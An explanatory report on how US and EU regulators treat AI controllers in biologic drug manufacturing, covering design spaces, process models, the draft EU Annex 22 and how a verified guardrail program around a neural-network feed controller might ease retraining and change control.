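Regulators approve a drug together with its manufacturing process. The marketing application describes the cells, the equipment, the limits for each production step and the tests on the product, and the company must keep to that description after approval. Inspectors visit the factory to check that the company does so and follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the general rules on equipment, staff, records and quality control.

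A company that wants to change its process must judge how much the change could affect the product, because that determines what it has to file.

| Possible effect on a biologic | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Supplement that FDA must approve before the company sells the changed product | Type II variation, which also needs approval first |
| Moderate | Supplement, usually filed 30 days before the company ships the product | Type IB variation, which goes ahead if the regulator does not object within 30 days |
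| Small | Entry in the next annual report | Type IA variation, which the company can report afterwards |

Replacing a fixed feeding schedule with an AI controller would probably count as a major change for a drug already on the market. Once regulators approve the controller, it may be able to adjust the feed thousands of times within approved limits without any filing.

### The design space

ICH guideline Q8 lets a company define those limits as a design space, the combinations of material properties and process settings that the company has shown to give acceptable quality. The company proposes the design space and the regulator assesses it. Moving within the design space does not count as a change, but leaving it normally does. A company can file ordinary fixed ranges instead.

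A design space can be more than a list of ranges, because settings affect one another. Suppose a company finds that its antibody tolerates less glucose at higher temperatures. With *T* for temperature in degrees Celsius and *G* for glucose in grams per litre, its design space might be

$$35 \le T \le 37, \qquad 1 \le G \le 6-(T-35)$$

Glucose may go up to 6 grams per litre at 35°C, but only up to 4 at 37°C. A tank at 37°C with 5 grams per litre is outside the region, although 37°C would be acceptable with 4 grams per litre, and 5 grams per litre would be acceptable at 35°C.

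This is already very close to a formal specification. A verifier could try to prove that a controller keeps *T* and *G* inside the region for every cell behaviour that the world model allows. The company's experiments provide evidence that a process inside the region makes a good product. Together, the proof and the experiments support the claim that the controlled process will make a good product. Biomanufacturing has an advantage over clinical trials here, because experts have already agreed on the limits and a regulator has approved them.

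However, a controller could stay inside a badly drawn design space and still make bad batches. Suppose glycation must stay below 6%, and the company draws the boundary where the average batch reaches 6%. If batches vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, half of those made at the boundary will fail. Where the average is 5%, only about 2% will fail. Human operators tend to aim for the middle of the range, but an AI rewarded for yield may operate near the boundary if yield is higher there. The company could limit failures at the boundary to 1% by drawing it where the average is about 4.8%.

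Under Q8, a company that established its design space through experiments in small tanks should also explain why that space would still hold at production scale, where mixing and cooling are different.

### Process analytical technology, real-time release and continuous manufacturing

A controller can respond only to what it can measure. FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025) describes process analytical technology as a system for designing, analysing and controlling production through timely measurements of materials and processes. The agency introduced this framework in 2004 to encourage companies to measure during production instead of relying on tests at the end. The laser probe in Banner and colleagues' tanks takes measurements of this kind. A company that uses such a probe has to show that the probe's estimates agree with a reference method. The company can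 then end a step when the material is ready instead of after a fixed time.

Real-time release testing goes further by letting a company use process data in place of some tests on the finished product. Staff must still review the batch before they release it. A model used this way needs strong evidence, because a wrong prediction could let a bad batch reach patients. ICH's 2011 advice on applying Q8 divides models into three groups by their effect on quality decisions. The bioreactor examples in the table are illustrations.

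| Impact | Role of the model | Bioreactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps the company develop the process | Choosing which feeds to test |
| Medium | Helps ensure quality, alongside other checks | Adjusting the feed inside the design space |
| High | Its prediction is a significant indicator of quality | Replacing a laboratory test for glycation |

ICH expects more validation for models with more impact. A glucose controller is probably a medium-impact model as long as laboratory staff still test the antibody. A proof about glucose would not justify dropping tests for viruses or sugar chains.

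ICH's Q13 guideline, which FDA issued in March 2023, covers continuous manufacturing, in which material enters and leaves the equipment throughout the run. The guideline applies to therapeutic proteins, so it is relevant to perfusion cultures. Companies have to understand how a disturbance spreads through the equipment and how to separate out the affected material. They often use a model for this. Under Q13, they should justify the model's assumptions, validate it and keep checking it in proportion to its impact.

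For example, suppose a fault spoils the product in a perfusion tank whose pumps replace one tank volume a day. If the liquid is perfectly mixed, the share of spoiled product still in the tank after *t* days is

$$e^{-t}$$

About 37% of the material remains in the tank after one day and 5% after three days. The company would have to discard the outflow for 4.6 days to get the share below 1%. A verifier could easily prove that a diversion rule achieves this, but the calculation would be wrong if part of the tank mixed poorly.

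### What FDA has said about models in production

FDA raised the same concern about mixing in its January 2025 draft guidance on checks during production. The draft does not apply to the manufacture of active ingredients, so it does not directly cover a bioreactor that makes an antibody. It is still the agency's clearest recent statement on using process models in commercial production.

Under one passage favourable to automatic control, minor adjustments to equipment or the process do not usually need separate approval from the quality unit, the staff who approve or reject batches. This applies if the adjustments stay within limits that the company has justified scientifically and the quality unit has approved in advance, and if the unit reviews the production data before deciding on the batch. A controller with a proof that it respects the limits fits this arrangement well, but an ordinary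 controller with hard-coded limits also fits it. The quality unit has to review the data in either case.

FDA is more cautious about relying on a model instead of testing the material. Eglovitch (2025), in *Advanced manufacturing*, quotes the agency as saying that it knows of no process model for which a company has shown that the assumptions will remain valid during routine production and that the model can detect when one fails. FDA's example is a model that assumes uniform mixing and cannot detect material clumping on the walls of the mixer. FDA's draft guidance therefore recommends pairing models with tests of the material or monitoring of the process.

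Three industry groups objected to the draft. The drug makers' association PhRMA argued that it contradicts ICH's guidelines, and the engineering society ISPE warned that excluding models as the main or only means of control could hold back new manufacturing methods. In the objections Eglovitch quotes, no group names a model that meets FDA's two conditions. FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in February 2026.

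A certificate would not meet the first condition, because it takes the model's assumptions as given. It could help with the second by listing which assumptions the company needs to monitor, such as the range of glucose uptake. Engineers would need a second probe elsewhere in the tank to detect poor mixing.

FDA's separate draft guidance on AI also covers production, and lists selecting manufacturing conditions as one use of AI. It includes a section on keeping an AI model credible over a drug's life cycle, but it does not endorse any particular AI technique.

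FDA has also acted against a company that relied too heavily on AI. Its warning letter to a maker of homeopathic drugs, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), reports that the firm used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. The firm had not validated its process before selling the products, and when inspectors pointed this out, it replied that the AI had never told it about the requirement. FDA now wants an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear any AI output used for GMP work. The letter concerns documents and does not discuss automatic control, but the same requirement for human review would presumably apply to an AI that drafts the specification for a certified controller.

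### The EU's draft Annex 22

Europe has gone further by drafting rules specifically for AI in drug production. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. PIC/S's draft, *Annex 22*, covers active substances as well as finished drugs, so it would apply to bioreactors. It applies to models trained on data and used in what the draft calls critical applications, where they directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

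For critical applications, the draft accepts only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. A neural network with frozen settings can meet both requirements. The draft states that models that keep learning during use, such as a controller that learns during a batch, should not be used in these applications. It also excludes generative AI, including large language models. An engineer could still use a language model to help write a conventional controller, since the language model would not be running the process.

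The draft asks the company to:

- describe the model's task and the full range of inputs it may encounter
- set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces
- test the model on representative data that its developers did not use
- record which inputs influenced its decisions, and have someone review whether they make sense
- control changes to the model and monitor its performance and inputs during use

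These requirements are better suited to an AI that sorts good vials from bad ones than to one that runs a bioreactor. Developers can test a sorting system on thousands of stored images. A controller's actions change what happens next, so records of old batches cannot fully show how those batches would have gone under its control, and the company would need simulations or new batches. The draft discourages generated test data unless the company fully justifies it, so the company might also have to justify simulated batches in detail. The draft does not mention formal proof, either as a requirement or as a substitute for testing.

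The final version may not keep the draft's exclusion of learning models. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. ISPE had asked regulators to allow learning, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that commenters favoured judging each use by its risk instead of by the type of technology.

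EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announced the workshop, lists questions about how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how companies should validate them, how guardrails can stay effective after a model is retrained, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the new publication date for the annex. The text was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

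### Retraining a certified controller

Suppose a company adds an AI controller to the perfusion tank from the earlier glucose example, in which each billion cells take up 0.15 to 0.40 grams of glucose a day. The tank stays at 35°C. The design space allows 1 to 6 grams of glucose per litre in the tank and 8 to 10 in the feed. A neural network chooses the feed after each reading, but a short program written by engineers limits its choice.

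| Measured glucose | Glucose in the feed |
|---|---|
| Below 2 g/L | Always 10 g/L |
| 2 to 5 g/L | The network chooses between 8 and 10 g/L |
| Above 5 g/L | Always 8 g/L |

As before, the richer feed makes glucose rise at the lower limit and the weaker feed makes it fall at the upper limit. Glucose therefore stays in range as long as the probe's error is less than 1 gram per litre, and proving this requires no assumption about the network.

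After 40 batches, the company retrains the network to increase yield. The table shows what each step would probably require if the draft Annex 22 were in force. The exact filing would depend on what the company told regulators in its original application.

| Step | Filing | Tests and records | Would the proof shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the first controller | Probably needs approval first in both the US and the EU | Software validation, tests on unseen data, comparison with the old schedule, new batches and product tests | It might replace some simulations and software tests, but no rule promises this |
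| Adjust the feed during a batch | None while the process stays in the design space | A log of readings and feeds, which the quality unit reviews before release | No |
| Retrain the network between batches | From none to prior approval, depending on the details filed and the likely effect on the product | A change record, an assessment of whether to retest, and usually new tests | It could help justify repeating fewer tests of glucose control |
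| Put the new version into use | Covered by the filing for retraining, if there is one | Protection against unauthorised changes, and monitoring of performance and inputs | No |
| Let the network learn during a batch | The draft annex excludes this | – | No |

A proof would help most when the company retrains the model. The draft requires the company to assess whether a changed model needs retesting and to fully justify any decision not to retest. The proof holds for any network, so the company could argue that it need not repeat its tests of whether glucose stays between 1 and 6.

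It would still need to test the antibody. The old network might have kept glucose at about 3 grams per litre, and the new one at about 5. At the rate assumed earlier, average glycation would rise from 3% to 5%, although the process never left its design space. The pattern of sugar chains could also change in ways nobody predicted.

If the company had instead certified the network itself, retraining would invalidate the certificate. The verifier would have to check the new network, and the developers would have to train it again if it failed. Keeping the proof in a separate program simplifies change control, but the program may sometimes block a feed that would have worked better.

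A company can also agree on future changes with the regulator in advance. Under ICH's Q12 guideline, the company can submit a protocol that specifies a planned change, the tests it will run and the results it must achieve. If the regulator accepts the protocol, the company may later make the change with a simpler filing. Such a protocol could keep the limiting program unchanged, allow retraining of the controller it limits and list the product tests for each new version. This seems the most practical way for a proof to save time under existing rules, although the regulator would still have to agree.

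The savings might be modest. Suppose retraining gives 5% more product at a plant that spends $100 million a year. Making the same quantity would cost about $4.8 million less a year. FDA aims to review within four months most manufacturing supplements that need prior approval, so avoiding that wait would be worth about $1.6 million. The industry would need nearly 190 such cases a year to save $300 million.

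### What is holding adoption back

Drug production seems well suited to proofs because much of it already depends on written limits. A certificate could give the quality unit better evidence that a complicated controller will respect those limits. It could also let a company use a neural network that nobody can fully explain, as long as a simpler program constrains its actions. HASH's interviews offer some support for this, since many supply-chain staff named opaque reasoning as a major obstacle to using AI.

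But regulators and companies mostly describe other obstacles. FDA objects to relying on models alone because their assumptions may fail unnoticed. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists process models and digital twins among the new topics that companies discussed with the agency's manufacturing specialists. It also lists model validation and audit frameworks among the remaining gaps in research on AI for regulatory assessment. In HASH's interviews, the most consistent problem was getting usable data.

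In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that lifting the ban on language models would make little difference, because companies would still have trouble meeting the other requirements in Annex 22 with them. For example, a company cannot easily show that its test data are new to a model if it doesn't know what the developer trained the model on. A drug company that trains a small network on its own batches would avoid that problem, but it would still need independent test data, which can be scarce for a new product, and it would have to explain the network's decisions.

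A case in the Pharmaceutical Online article shows how an AI can fail even when people check every output. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, advised a company whose AI rated the seriousness of production problems. Staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. After several months, a review found that the AI had never rated any problem at one site as high risk. Its developers had trained it on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. Checking whether the inputs resembled the training data might have revealed the mistake, but a proof that the software followed its specification would not have.

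Data integrity raises a similar problem, because inspectors need to know that readings are complete and unaltered. A certificate of what a controller will do with a correct reading does not show that the reading is genuine. Companies need access controls and audit trails for that, with or without AI.

There is little survey evidence on how much each obstacle matters. European Pharmaceutical Review quotes figures on investment plans for the next twelve months, with 65% planning to invest in AI for predictive maintenance and 61% in machine learning. These figures show interest in AI, but not why companies might hesitate to let it control production. Predictive maintenance is also easier to start with, because software that warns of a failing pump does not have to control what the cells are fed.

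Validation, data and change control therefore seem to be bigger obstacles than a lack of proof. The evidence is not conclusive, because few people in the industry have had the chance to use a certified controller, and the rest may not ask for something they have never seen. Inspectors would need training too. Pütz's publisher reports that the PIC/S committee supported setting up a group of AI experts in November 2026.

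EMA has asked what evidence would show that guardrails are reliable, and suggested validation data, stress tests and failure analyses as examples. If the final Annex 22 allows learning models behind adequate guardrails, a proof that a guardrail works whatever the model does would become much more useful. If it still excludes these models, a controller will not be allowed to learn during a batch in a European factory, even with such a proof.
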